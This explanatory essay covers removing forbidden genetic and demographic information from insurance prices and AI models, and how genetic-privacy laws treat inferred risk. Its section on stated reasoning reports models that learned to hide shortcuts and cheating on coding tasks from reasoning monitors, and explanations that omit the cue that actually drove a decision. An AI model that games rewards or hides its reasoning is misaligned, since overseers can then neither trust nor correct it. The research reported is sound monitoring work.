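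Corrected prices can still correlate with G. In the example, people with G pay about 14 more on average than people without it, because more of them are in group A and share its legitimate extra cost. Under ordinary prices, the difference is about 52. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, found a similar conflict in a case where the natural price satisfied none of the three most popular tests of fairness between groups. A law that requires both equal average prices and freedom from proxies may therefore impose two different requirements.

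### Keeping the total right

Both sets of prices in the example average 147.5, so the insurer collects enough to pay its claims. This works because G adds the same amount in each group. If it added 400 in group A and 200 in group B, the average claim would be 172.5. The corrected prices would be 210 and 140, which average 157.5, so the insurer would lose 15 per customer.

It could add 15 to every price or raise all prices by the same percentage. Lindholm and colleagues also allow weights other than the population shares. Here, treating everyone as having a 26% chance of G would give prices of 234 and 152, which average 172.5. The price still does not depend on how common G is in a customer's own group.

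An example with invented health insurance data illustrates the problem, with sex as the forbidden variable. Women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers, and they claim more often than men with the same smoking habits. If an insurer ignores sex when setting prices, smokers therefore pay more partly because most of them are women. The correction lowers the expected number of claims used to price a smoker's policy from 0.229 to 0.200, and raises the number for a non-smoker from 0.176 to 0.184. Across the whole portfolio, the corrected figures add up to 110.77 claims, compared with the actual 112. Giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their true share of 44.8% makes the totals match.

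### What the correction costs

The insurer needs data on the forbidden variable to calculate a corrected price, because it must estimate what customers cost with and without G. A rule against collecting genetic information can therefore stop insurers from removing its influence. However, the insurer does not need to know whether the customer it is pricing has G. It could estimate the costs from a sample of volunteers, or an independent body could hold the genetic data and give insurers only the finished price formula. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) examines how to calculate such prices when insurers have only privacy-protected versions of the data.

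A sample may still lack the people needed to estimate a cost. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a girls' college, which has no male graduates whose costs could be measured. Similarly, if everyone in a patients' group has the same variant, the insurer cannot estimate what a member without it would cost. The insurer must then drop membership from the model or make an assumption that nobody can check.

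Prince and Schwarcz add that measuring how strongly a forbidden variable predicts claims might tempt an insurer to use it deliberately. They also doubt that regulators would have the expertise to check an insurer's calculation, especially for a complicated model.

The correction also lets competitors undercut an insurer that applies it. Each group B customer costs 120 to insure but pays 140, so a rival using ordinary prices could offer them cover at 125 and still earn 5 on each. The first insurer would be left with group A, whose members cost 230 each but pay only 170. It would have to raise their price to 230, and the correction would then help nobody. A rule requiring corrected prices must therefore apply to every insurer in the market.

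Even then, each insurer would lose 60 on every customer in group A and gain 20 on every customer in group B. It could obey the pricing rule but advertise only where group B is likely to see it. Prince and Schwarcz describe US health insurers responding similarly to pricing limits, by aiming their marketing at healthier people. Risk adjustment between insurers could remove the incentive to do this.

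Customers who know whether they have G may also respond to the correction. In group A, it lowers the price for people without G from 230 to 170, for cover that costs the insurer 130. In group B, it raises the price for people without G from 120 to 140, for cover that costs 100. People in group B without G make up about two-thirds of all customers, so the correction gives most of the market a stronger reason to leave.

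## Removing forbidden information from models

The corrected price averages out the forbidden variable at the last step, after the insurer has estimated its effect. Many developers try to remove the information earlier, so that the model can't use it. They can delete variables, rewrite the text that a model reads, or change the intermediate numbers that it calculates. They can also tell a language model to ignore the information.

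### Deleting variables and their proxies

Deleting the forbidden variable is easy but often leaves most of the information behind. Ceccon and colleagues tested for this redundant encoding by measuring how well a second model could recover the deleted variable. The table shows their results on several standard datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Deleted variable | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---:|
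| Chest X-rays | Sex | 99.8% |
| US census records | Marital status | 98.9% |
| US census records | Sex | 93.5% |
| German loan records | Age | 79.4% |
| US criminal records | Ethnicity | 69.4% |

The researchers then repeatedly deleted the strongest remaining proxy until the second model did no better than chance. To test whether this made predictions fairer, they corrupted the training records. In the census data, for example, they relabelled high-earning women as low earners, then compared the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified. With every proxy in place, relabelling all of these women widened the gap between the two shares from 8 to 55 percentage points. Deleting proxies reduced the damage, because a model has trouble learning a false rule about women if it cannot tell which records are theirs.

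Insurers would gain less from this, since their claims records show what they paid. They would also lose legitimate information. In the earlier family-history example, $500 of the $1,500 surcharge had nothing to do with the gene variant, so the law allows it. Deleting family history removes that $500 along with the forbidden $1,000. If one customer in five has an affected relative, everybody then pays $1,500 in total, whereas the corrected prices would be $1,900 with a family history and $1,400 without one.

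### Rewriting text

Free text, such as a doctor's letter or a job application, has no column to delete, so anonymisation software searches it for names, dates and places and masks them. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, tested how much this protects people. They listed the personal facts that a reader could infer about everyone mentioned in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a set of invented online posts. They then anonymised the texts in four different ways and asked a language model to infer the same facts from the anonymised versions.

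In the court judgments, a standard masking program removed 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, but protected only 33% of the personal facts. GPT-4.1, told to find and redact personal information, protected 67% of those facts, but its redacted texts were less useful. They scored 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the masking program's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines readability, meaning and similarity to the original wording.

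A third method has one model guess a person's traits and another rewrite the text that revealed them, then repeats the process. It protected 87% of the facts in the posts, which averaged 260 characters, but the same method and model protected only 36% in the judgments, which averaged about 3,900. Long documents contain more clues, and the method concentrates on one person while leaving clues about others. Leaving those clues would be a serious weakness in a medical file, because a relative's illness is evidence about the applicant's genes.

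Average protection can also hide large differences between traits. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes personal clues unless the writer needs them to make their point. On Reddit posts, it cut a language model's accuracy at inferring eight traits from 65% to 35% while keeping the text highly usable. Accuracy fell from 59% to 10% for location but only from 89% to 73% for gender, and it did not fall for income.

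Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Tracking Me!* that rewriting can only reduce such inferences, and that traits with few possible values, such as gender, are especially hard to protect. Whether someone carries a particular variant also has only two possible answers, and an insurer can profit from even a weak clue to the right one.

Yan and colleagues propose adding a string of characters to a text that makes language models refuse to guess. Combined with their rewriting method, the string cut the accuracy of openly available models from around 50% to below 5%. This could protect someone who posts online from strangers running automated searches. It would do little to stop an insurer, which could delete the string or train its own model and use the many clues still in the text.

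### Training against an adversary

A neural network converts the data on each applicant into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and calculates its answer from that list. We can picture the representation as a point in space, with one dimension for each number. If nobody could infer the forbidden variable from an applicant's point, the later steps of the calculation could not use it either.

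One way to remove a forbidden variable from a model is to train two networks together. The main network learns to predict the outcome, while a second network, the adversary, is trained to recover the forbidden variable from the main network's representation. Training also rewards the main network when the adversary fails. Once the adversary does no better than chance, the representation appears to no longer contain the variable.

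In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg showed that this appearance can be misleading. They trained networks on social media posts until the adversary did little better than chance. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it recovered the writers' traits well above chance. The main network had learned to make one particular adversary fail, which is easier than removing the information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that newer adversarial methods still leave protected traits partly recoverable.

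### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure replaces this contest with a direct calculation. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, so each customer is a point on a sheet of paper. All carriers of a variant are three steps from the left edge, half of them one step above the middle of the page and half one step below. All non-carriers are one step from the left edge, at middle height. The average carrier and the average non-carrier are therefore at the same height but two steps apart horizontally.

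LEACE moves the points so that the two averages coincide. Here it gives everyone the same horizontal position, which leaves carriers at heights of +1 and −1 and non-carriers at 0. In a real network, with thousands of dimensions, the formula also accounts for correlations among those dimensions. It makes the averages equal with the linear adjustment that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared change.

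He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this guarantees a linear reader, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, can estimate the variable no better than by giving the same answer for everyone. In the example, any weighted score has the same average for carriers and non-carriers. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit the formula, but not necessarily for new customers.

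A nonlinear reader can identify every carrier by squaring each customer's height, which gives 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two points in each group, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. This is a practical problem because the later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so the network can learn to use the information that LEACE leaves behind.

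He and colleagues also prove that when the forbidden variable is associated with the outcome, linear erasure involves a choice between removing that variable and keeping information about the outcome. In their main medical example, hospitals share representations of chest X-rays to help detect collapsed lungs. The sensitive fact is whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Because the tube and the diagnosis are correlated, erasing signs of the tube also removes signs of a collapsed lung.

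A linear eraser can hide the tube among all patients or among patients with the same diagnosis, but it cannot do both and still keep any linear signal of the diagnosis. When the researchers applied LEACE, which works across all patients, a reader could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They then adapted LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis. This restored most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and kept leakage within each diagnosis within a margin they had set in advance, although the diagnosis still reveals something about who has a tube.

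That is acceptable when a hospital shares data for diagnosis, but the same approach would defeat a ban on insurers using genetic information. In insurance, it would hide the variant among customers with equal claims but still let prices reflect carriers' higher average claims. Carriers would then lose the subsidy that the ban was supposed to give them.

### Erasing more than a linear reader can find

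*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described erasing information so that nonlinear models cannot recover it as largely an open problem. Akbari and colleagues have since developed Obliviator, which measures how strongly a representation depends on the unwanted trait, including through nonlinear relationships. It then changes the representation in many small steps. Each step reduces that dependence and is designed to keep information that helps with the permitted task.

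One test of Obliviator used short biographies, with profession as the permitted task and gender as the unwanted trait. Men and women within the same profession could still be told apart after earlier nonlinear methods were applied, but the two groups overlapped after Obliviator. It preserved more accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of erasure, and it lost less accuracy with more capable language models, whose representations keep different traits more separate.

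Another approach, used in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, matches the points of one group with those of the other so that the groups coincide exactly and no reader can tell them apart. In the earlier example, carriers and non-carriers would end up at the same heights in the same proportions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to learn a representation that is independent of the unwanted trait. It notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees.

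These methods improve on linear erasure, but they are difficult to check on a large network. Even if an inspector trains several powerful readers and none can recover the forbidden information, a different reader might, as the adversarial experiments showed.

### Why complete removal costs accuracy

If the groups differ in their average outcome, even a perfect method would make predictions wrong on average for at least one group. Suppose one customer in five has a forbidden trait, and these customers claim 300 on average while everyone else claims 100. Predictions that are right on average within each group must average 300 for the first group and 100 for the second, so anyone who sees a customer's prediction learns something about which group the customer is in.

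If predictions reveal nothing about the variable, they must have the same average in both groups. The overall average is 140, so predictions will be 160 too low on average for people with the variable and 40 too high for the others. In general, if a share *p* of people have the variable and the group averages are μ₁ and μ₀, complete removal adds at least

*p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

to the average squared error, compared with the same predictions after adding the group difference back. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 200², or 6,400, which is equivalent to an error of 80 for every customer. Better technology cannot avoid this, because the calculation does not depend on how the model works. If the two groups have the same average outcome, the formula gives a minimum cost of zero.

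He and colleagues give a way to calculate how much a perfect prediction must reveal. Suppose 60% of people who carry a variant develop a disease, and 20% of non-carriers do. Someone who knows only who will develop the disease can rank a random carrier above a random non-carrier 70% of the time (½ + (0.6 − 0.2)/2), counting ties as half. The permitted prediction would reveal this much even if the developer had erased every other trace of the variant.

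A genetic ban is meant to make an insurer's predictions somewhat less accurate in setting prices, since carriers are supposed to pay less than their expected claims. But complete removal does more than stop the insurer from acting on the variant. It enforces a rule against unequal outcomes, which would also limit what the insurer could charge for high cholesterol. The corrected price is a better fit for a rule against acting on the variant.

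### Telling a language model to ignore a fact

When a language model reads an entire application and recommends a decision, the easiest safeguard is to instruct it not to consider certain facts. The best evidence on whether this works comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which candidates to interview. They took about 110 real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest different races and sexes, and tested four anti-bias instructions. Some reminded the model of discrimination law, while others told it to check for hidden assumptions.

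In a simple test, the instructions nearly eliminated the differences. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

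The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in the company description caused them, but removing it made little difference.

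Removing names did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added membership of a university alumni group to anonymised résumés, the models favoured candidates from historically Black universities, such as Howard, over those from mostly white ones, such as Georgetown. Universities also differ in prestige and location, so this alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. But erasing the models' internal signal of race greatly reduced the preference, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

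### Editing the model instead

To erase that signal, Karvonen and Marks gave open models invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes and recorded the models' internal numbers. The average points for two groups define a direction, along which one group is typically further than the other. The researchers then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. If *v* is the candidate's point, *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint, the edited point is

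*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the candidate's position along the direction. If one group averages 5 along it and the other averages 1, everybody moves to 3. The researchers made this edit at every layer of the network and for every piece of text it processed.

The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when only a candidate's university suggested their race, although the researchers had found the direction using scenarios that signalled race openly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In settings that had shown no bias, the overall share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

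The edit probably held up better than the instructions because it changes the same signal whatever else the prompt contains. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It also removes only a linear signal, so some of the information may remain in the model, although whatever remained had little effect on these decisions. Nobody has shown that the edit would work for a genetic risk. A developer would need suitable examples of carriers and non-carriers, and a risk that the model infers from many weak clues may not lie along a single direction.

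### Later tests of hiring decisions

Later studies have found similar but often smaller biases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Where they found an effect of race or gender, it was about 3 to 5 percentage points and favoured Black or female candidates.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Every newer model showed either no clear racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap for race or gender. The prompts did not include instructions against bias or describe a company's culture, so these smaller gaps do not contradict the results from the more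 realistic setting.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The male versions received estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. Telling the model to act as a senior expert with fairness training did not remove the gap. Part of the gap came from wording rather than names and pronouns, since the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" where the female versions used "people manager". An employer might consider some of these differences relevant to pay.

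*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other instructions, one asking the model to explain its reasoning and one encouraging diversity. Neither consistently reduced gender bias. An employer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked for one model or decision will work for another.

### Information that stays inside

A model can also treat groups equally while still representing the forbidden variable. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The main model they tested, Google's Gemma 3, treated the two groups equally, but the average difference between its representations of the two groups grew through almost all of its layers.

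To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added the average difference back at particular layers, at up to 40 times its normal size. At some middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions of one kind. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction in Gemma was the weaker one in another model, Qwen2.5. With such a large amplification, the test shows how the information could affect the model's decisions, not how it normally does.

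This alone is not evidence that the model broke a ban, because a model can contain information without using it in its decisions. Gemma's ordinary decisions were consistent with that. But a small change could make the model start using the information. Tripathy and Buckmann got another language model to rewrite the prompt until Gemma became biased against applicants with typically Black names. They also produced a consistent bias by training fewer than 6,000 parameters added to a single layer, without changing the model's original parameters. A lender should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

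### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their steps before answering, but a regulator who reads these steps may miss forbidden reasoning. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the stated reasoning of several models in the settings where they had found bias, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's stated reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either.

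Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its explanation mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation sounded reasonable, and the inconsistency was visible only when the researchers compared them.

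In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, researchers trained a small model to approve loans by nationality or gender, using rules such as approving every Canadian, so they knew the real rule. The model learned to decide entirely by the chosen trait but rarely mentioned it.

However, a model's written reasoning can still be informative when it leaves out a fact. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) studied hints placed in questions and found that they appeared in models' written reasoning much more often when the models had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Even hints that did not appear could affect a model's answer through the steps it wrote down. Written reasoning can therefore help an investigator discover a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that there is none.

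A model's written reasoning becomes even weaker evidence if developers train the model to produce acceptable reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reading the reasoning alone would have made the training look much more successful than it was. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

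An insurer could create the same problem by penalising its model for mentioning genetic risk. The model might stop mentioning the risk but still use it to set prices, and the penalty would have removed useful evidence of the violation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the most advanced models are doing.

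### Promises a developer can test

The most reliable test is to change a cue, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, is the gap of 2.1 percentage points. If decisions change this often, a developer would need about 9,000 pairs to measure the gap to within half a percentage point.

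The developer should also report how many decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Another model, Gemma 4, had a gap of only 0.7 points, but the name changed its decision in 547 pairs. If a model's answers vary at random, the developer can run the same applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance.

This works well for a name or membership of a Facebook group. It is harder for a gene, because the developer has no gene entry to change, only many weak clues to the gene. The developer can change several clues together, but some of them, such as cholesterol, may lawfully affect the price. The developer must then separate the permitted effect from the forbidden one, as in calculating the corrected price, before deciding whether the model has passed.

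| Promise | Can the developer test it? |
|---|---|
| Changing certain cues changes no more than a stated share of decisions | Yes, for those cues, that version of the model and the settings tested |
| People with and without the forbidden variable pay the same on average | Yes, using a sample of people for whom the variable is known |
| A particular kind of reader cannot recover the variable from the model's internal numbers | Yes, for that kind of reader and data like those tested |
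| No reader could ever recover the variable | No, except where the developer can prove that the groups' representations coincide exactly |
| The model never considered the forbidden fact | No |

The last promise fails because neither a model's internal representations nor its explanations can establish whether a forbidden fact affected a decision. Gemma represented race when making mortgage decisions but did not treat the two groups differently. Claude's decisions changed with the applicant's religion, even though it gave ordinary financial reasons for them.

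## How statutes draw the line around forbidden information

Nobody can check whether a model used a forbidden fact, so legislators have mostly banned conduct that leaves a record, such as asking an applicant for a test result. Australia's 2026 Act also covers some inferences, but its wording is ambiguous about which ones.

### What Australia's Act forbids

Sections 33E to 33H of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, bar insurers from soliciting or using *protected genetic information* to assess an applicant for life insurance. The term covers the results of genetic tests on the applicant or a blood relative. It also covers the fact that either of them has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to take one, since a doctor's recommendation is itself evidence of risk.

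Under the Act, genetic testing includes any analysis of information from a person's DNA, RNA or chromosomes, whatever its purpose. Analysis of proteins, metabolites and other biomarkers counts only if its purpose is to infer a genetic variant or predict the person's risk of a future disease. The same condition applies to epigenetic tests, which measure chemical changes that affect how genes work.

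Insurers may still consider any disease a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a blood relative, even if a DNA test led to the diagnosis. An insurer may not ask whether a healthy woman's mother tested positive for a BRCA variant, but it may ask whether her mother had breast cancer and whether her aunt had ovarian cancer. The insurer could use the answers to infer much of what the test would have shown.

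To prove a breach, the regulator must show that someone solicited or used protected information for underwriting, and that the insurer took the results of that underwriting into account. Liability is strict, so the regulator need not show that the insurer knew, but an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is a defence to the criminal charge. The insurer is liable even if an outside company did the underwriting. The maximum civil penalty is A$1.65 million, according to Cueto.

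The regulator also does not have to show that the price changed, because section 33H makes it irrelevant whether the information affected the result. An Australian insurer that feeds a test result into its model breaks the law even if the model gives it no weight. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, count proxy use only when a step in the model influences the output. The Australian rule is simpler to enforce, because an inspector only has to find the information among the inputs. But it also means that an insurer cannot defend itself by showing that its prices were equal, and that a difference in prices is not enough to establish a breach.

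Soliciting protected information includes asking for a kind of information that contains it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) reports that the government meant this to stop insurers from requesting full medical records that might include test results. An insurer that receives a result by accident may handle and dispose of it without breaking the law. The limit on requesting records may do more than the definition of genetic testing to keep insurers from inferring genetic information, since medical records contain many of the best clues to a rare variant. Financial advisers told a parliamentary inquiry that doctors would have to check files more carefully before releasing them, which could cause delays and raise costs.

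### Whether the Act covers a model's inferences

Suppose the woman with familial hypercholesterolaemia applies for insurance in Australia, and the insurer's model uses her cholesterol level to estimate the probability that she carries the variant. This closely fits the definition of genetic testing, because the model analyses a biomarker to infer a genotype. However, the Act protects information about testing that a person has "undergone", and a woman who gave blood for an ordinary cholesterol test may not have undergone an analysis that an insurer's computer ran years later. The Act's purpose supports reading "undergone" broadly enough to cover that analysis, but a court would have to decide.

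If the model instead infers her risk from shopping, location or browsing data, the inference is probably outside the ban. This data doesn't come from her genes or her body's chemistry, so analysing it isn't genetic testing. Purchase records that suggest she has taken a genetic test or plans to, such as a receipt for a home DNA kit, are an exception because the Act protects that fact separately.

A model trained only to predict claims is harder to classify. It may reconstruct genetic risk without producing a separate estimate of it, and nobody ran it to infer a genotype. The regulator could argue that the model analyses biomarkers to predict future disease, which also counts as genetic testing. But the definition is too wide if read that literally, because it would also forbid an ordinary blood test for cholesterol, a biomarker insurers have long used to predict heart disease. The Actuaries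 Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance* assumes that insurers may still use signs and symptoms of disease, and Parliament is unlikely to have intended anything else. The definition is also too narrow to cover genetic risk inferred from shopping data.

| What the insurer's model does | Does the plain text cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers a variant from a blood test | Probably |
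| Uses the purchase of a home DNA kit | Probably |
| Predicts claims from blood tests, with no separate genetic estimate | Unclear |
| Infers a variant from shopping or location data | Probably not |
| Notices that a healthy young woman has yearly breast scans | Probably not |

The Australian Human Rights Commission worried that insurers could infer a person's genetic status without seeing a test result, because carriers of dangerous variants often have frequent scans or take preventive medicine. According to the Australian Parliament's *Key issues*, the commission wanted the definition to include genetic information inferred from a person's medical care "or any other indirect method". Jane Tiller, a public health researcher at Monash University, asked for a similar change. Another submission wanted the ban to cover risk scores and other proxies substantially informed by genetic data.

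The committee recommended passing the bill without these changes. It said many of the proposals fitted the bill's purpose, but that it was unclear how necessary they were. It also noted that the government could adjust the definition by regulation and that reviews would happen every five years. An insurer could cite this history as evidence that Parliament chose not to ban inference, but a customer could reply that the committee thought the existing words might already be enough.

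*The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's cautious advice to insurers, recommends removing "any direct or indirect reliance on genetic test results" from their risk models, including automated tools and older systems. This would cover a model built using customers' past results, but it does not clearly cover one that has never had access to a test result and infers genetic risk from other data.

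The Australian Treasury's draft *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026* (2026) do not settle the matter, because they do not mention inference or algorithms. They confirm that the ban covers testing for 14 inherited conditions, including BRCA-related cancers, Huntington's disease and familial hypercholesterolaemia, but the list is not exhaustive. The Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI) asked for amendments to avoid "unintended compliance risk" (CALI, *Exposure draft and explanatory statement*).

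The Australian draft is meant to separate an inherited risk from a disease. Under the Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), a test result showing the Huntington's mutation is protected, but a diagnosis based on symptoms is not. Familial hypercholesterolaemia is harder to classify because a doctor can diagnose it from cholesterol readings and family history while the patient still feels well. If a woman keeps her home genetic test result to herself, the insurer cannot use it. If she takes it to a doctor who confirms the disorder, the insurer can probably use the diagnosis. The ban would then discourage her from seeking treatment, although the government wanted it to encourage people to look after their health.

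The government could quickly protect estimates of genetic risk that a model infers from other data, because it can make regulations declaring any information to be protected. But its regulations can also declare information not to be protected, and they override the definitions in the Act. The Human Rights Commission objected to this power for that reason.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority's updated rules cover complaints about misuse of genetic results, according to *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints* (Libatique, 2026). An applicant can easily complain about a question on a form. But someone who receives a high quote normally can't tell whether it reflects a genetic risk inferred by a model or something else, so complaints are unlikely to reveal that genetic information was reconstructed.

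### How North American laws differ

The main US law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), covers family history, which the Australian Act lets insurers use. GINA's definition of genetic information includes diseases that have appeared in a person's relatives, visits to a genetic counsellor and participation in genetic research. Prince and Schwarcz explain that Congress included family history because a ban on using test results would not reassure people if employers could guess the results from family history. They note that in a review of GINA's first ten years in court, no employee had claimed to suffer because of a test result. The cases mostly concerned family history and improper collection of information.

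GINA's definition of a genetic test covers analysis of proteins and metabolites, but only if the analysis detects a genotype, mutation or chromosomal change. An algorithm that raises the estimated chance of a variant from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10 may not count as detecting the variant. Federal rules for employers come closer to covering such inferences, because they treat an internet search likely to turn up genetic information as a request for it, even if the employer never contacts the worker.

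GINA also protects people only if they have no symptoms of the disease. *The law of genetic privacy* points out that the Affordable Care Act gives broader protection in health insurance, because it forbids discrimination based on any health condition. A health insurer that can't charge sick people more has little reason to infer who carries genes that might cause illness.

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act defines genetic tests more narrowly but protects insurance policies of any size. Its definition covers tests that analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes for purposes such as predicting disease. The Act forbids companies to demand a test or its results, and requires them to get written consent before collecting or using the results. The definition probably covers the most common epigenetic tests, which measure chemical tags attached to DNA, but it would not cover a test that estimated the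 same risk from proteins in the blood. An insurer could therefore avoid the ban by switching to such a test and still get much of the same information.

Florida's statute covers routine blood and urine analysis only if it is conducted "purposefully to obtain genetic information", and it does not cover questions about family history. It also lets life insurers read an applicant's medical records, whereas the Australian rule on soliciting is meant to keep them from requesting the full file. An insurer that trained a model on such records only to predict deaths could say that it had no genetic purpose, even if the model had learned to recognise carriers.

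| Law | Relative's diagnosed disease | Variant inferred from a blood test | Genetic risk inferred from shopping data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Act | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| GINA | Covered | Covered if the analysis detects a variant | Probably not covered |
| Canada's Act | Not covered | Covered only if the test analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes | Not covered |
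| Florida's statute | Not covered | Covered if the purpose is genetic | Probably not covered |

US state legislators have worked on a model act that contains the phrase "based solely on". A ban that covers only decisions based solely on genetic information forbids almost nothing. Life insurers always consider an applicant's age, so no price they charge is based solely on a test result. A ban on decisions based "in whole or in part" on genetic information would avoid this problem.

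In "Genetic information in insurance" (*Science*, February 2026), Anya Prince and Theresa Eckel found other gaps in state laws. According to the summary in *Genetic Privacy Laws Have Loopholes* (2026), some states define genetic information so narrowly that they may leave out polygenic indexes and risk estimates produced by algorithms. Some protect an applicant's test result but not a sibling's. Others forbid insurers to cancel a policy because of genetic information but let them use it to set the price.

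Some states forbid only "unfair discrimination", a phrase borrowed from general insurance law. Insurers can argue that a price is fair if it matches the customer's risk, so the ban does not stop them from using accurate predictions. Prince and Eckel recommend that statutes forbid specified uses outright, including underwriting and pricing, and expressly cover derived risk scores. They also want enforcement that does not depend on customers discovering violations.

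*Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) similarly calls for a legal definition of genetic data that keeps up with modern technology. A broader definition would cover a genetic risk score that an insurer buys or calculates, but it might not cover a model that sets a price from permitted data without producing a score.

### Rules about inference

European data protection law covers a wider range of inferences. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some people's declarations of private interests to be published online (case C-184/20). A declaration could name a spouse or partner, and readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from the name. The court ruled that the special protection for sensitive data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

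The court later applied this reasoning to the kinds of data an insurer might use. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that records of visits to certain websites can be sensitive data, whether or not the inference drawn from them is correct or intended. In 2024, it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy count as health data, even if the buyer might have wanted the medicine for someone else. An insurer that used shopping records to estimate disease risk would therefore struggle to argue that those records weren't health data.

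A leaked draft of the European Commission's November 2025 reforms would have limited this protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published.

The GDPR protects both cholesterol readings and DNA tests, and it permits the use of either with explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if an applicant who refuses can't get cover. Even so, the GDPR's rule is weaker than the Australian ban, under which an insurer may not use a bad DNA test result even if the applicant agrees.

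Dani (2026) argues in *Insurtech and Protection of the Person in the Processing of Genetic Data* that EU and Italian law already bar insurers from inferring genetic profiles. The GDPR defines genetic data as resulting "in particular" from a biological sample, which leaves room for other sources. It also restricts fully automated decisions, and the Court of Justice has extended this restriction to decisions in which a human merely approves the computer's answer. But both rules have exceptions for consent, so they do not ban such inference completely.

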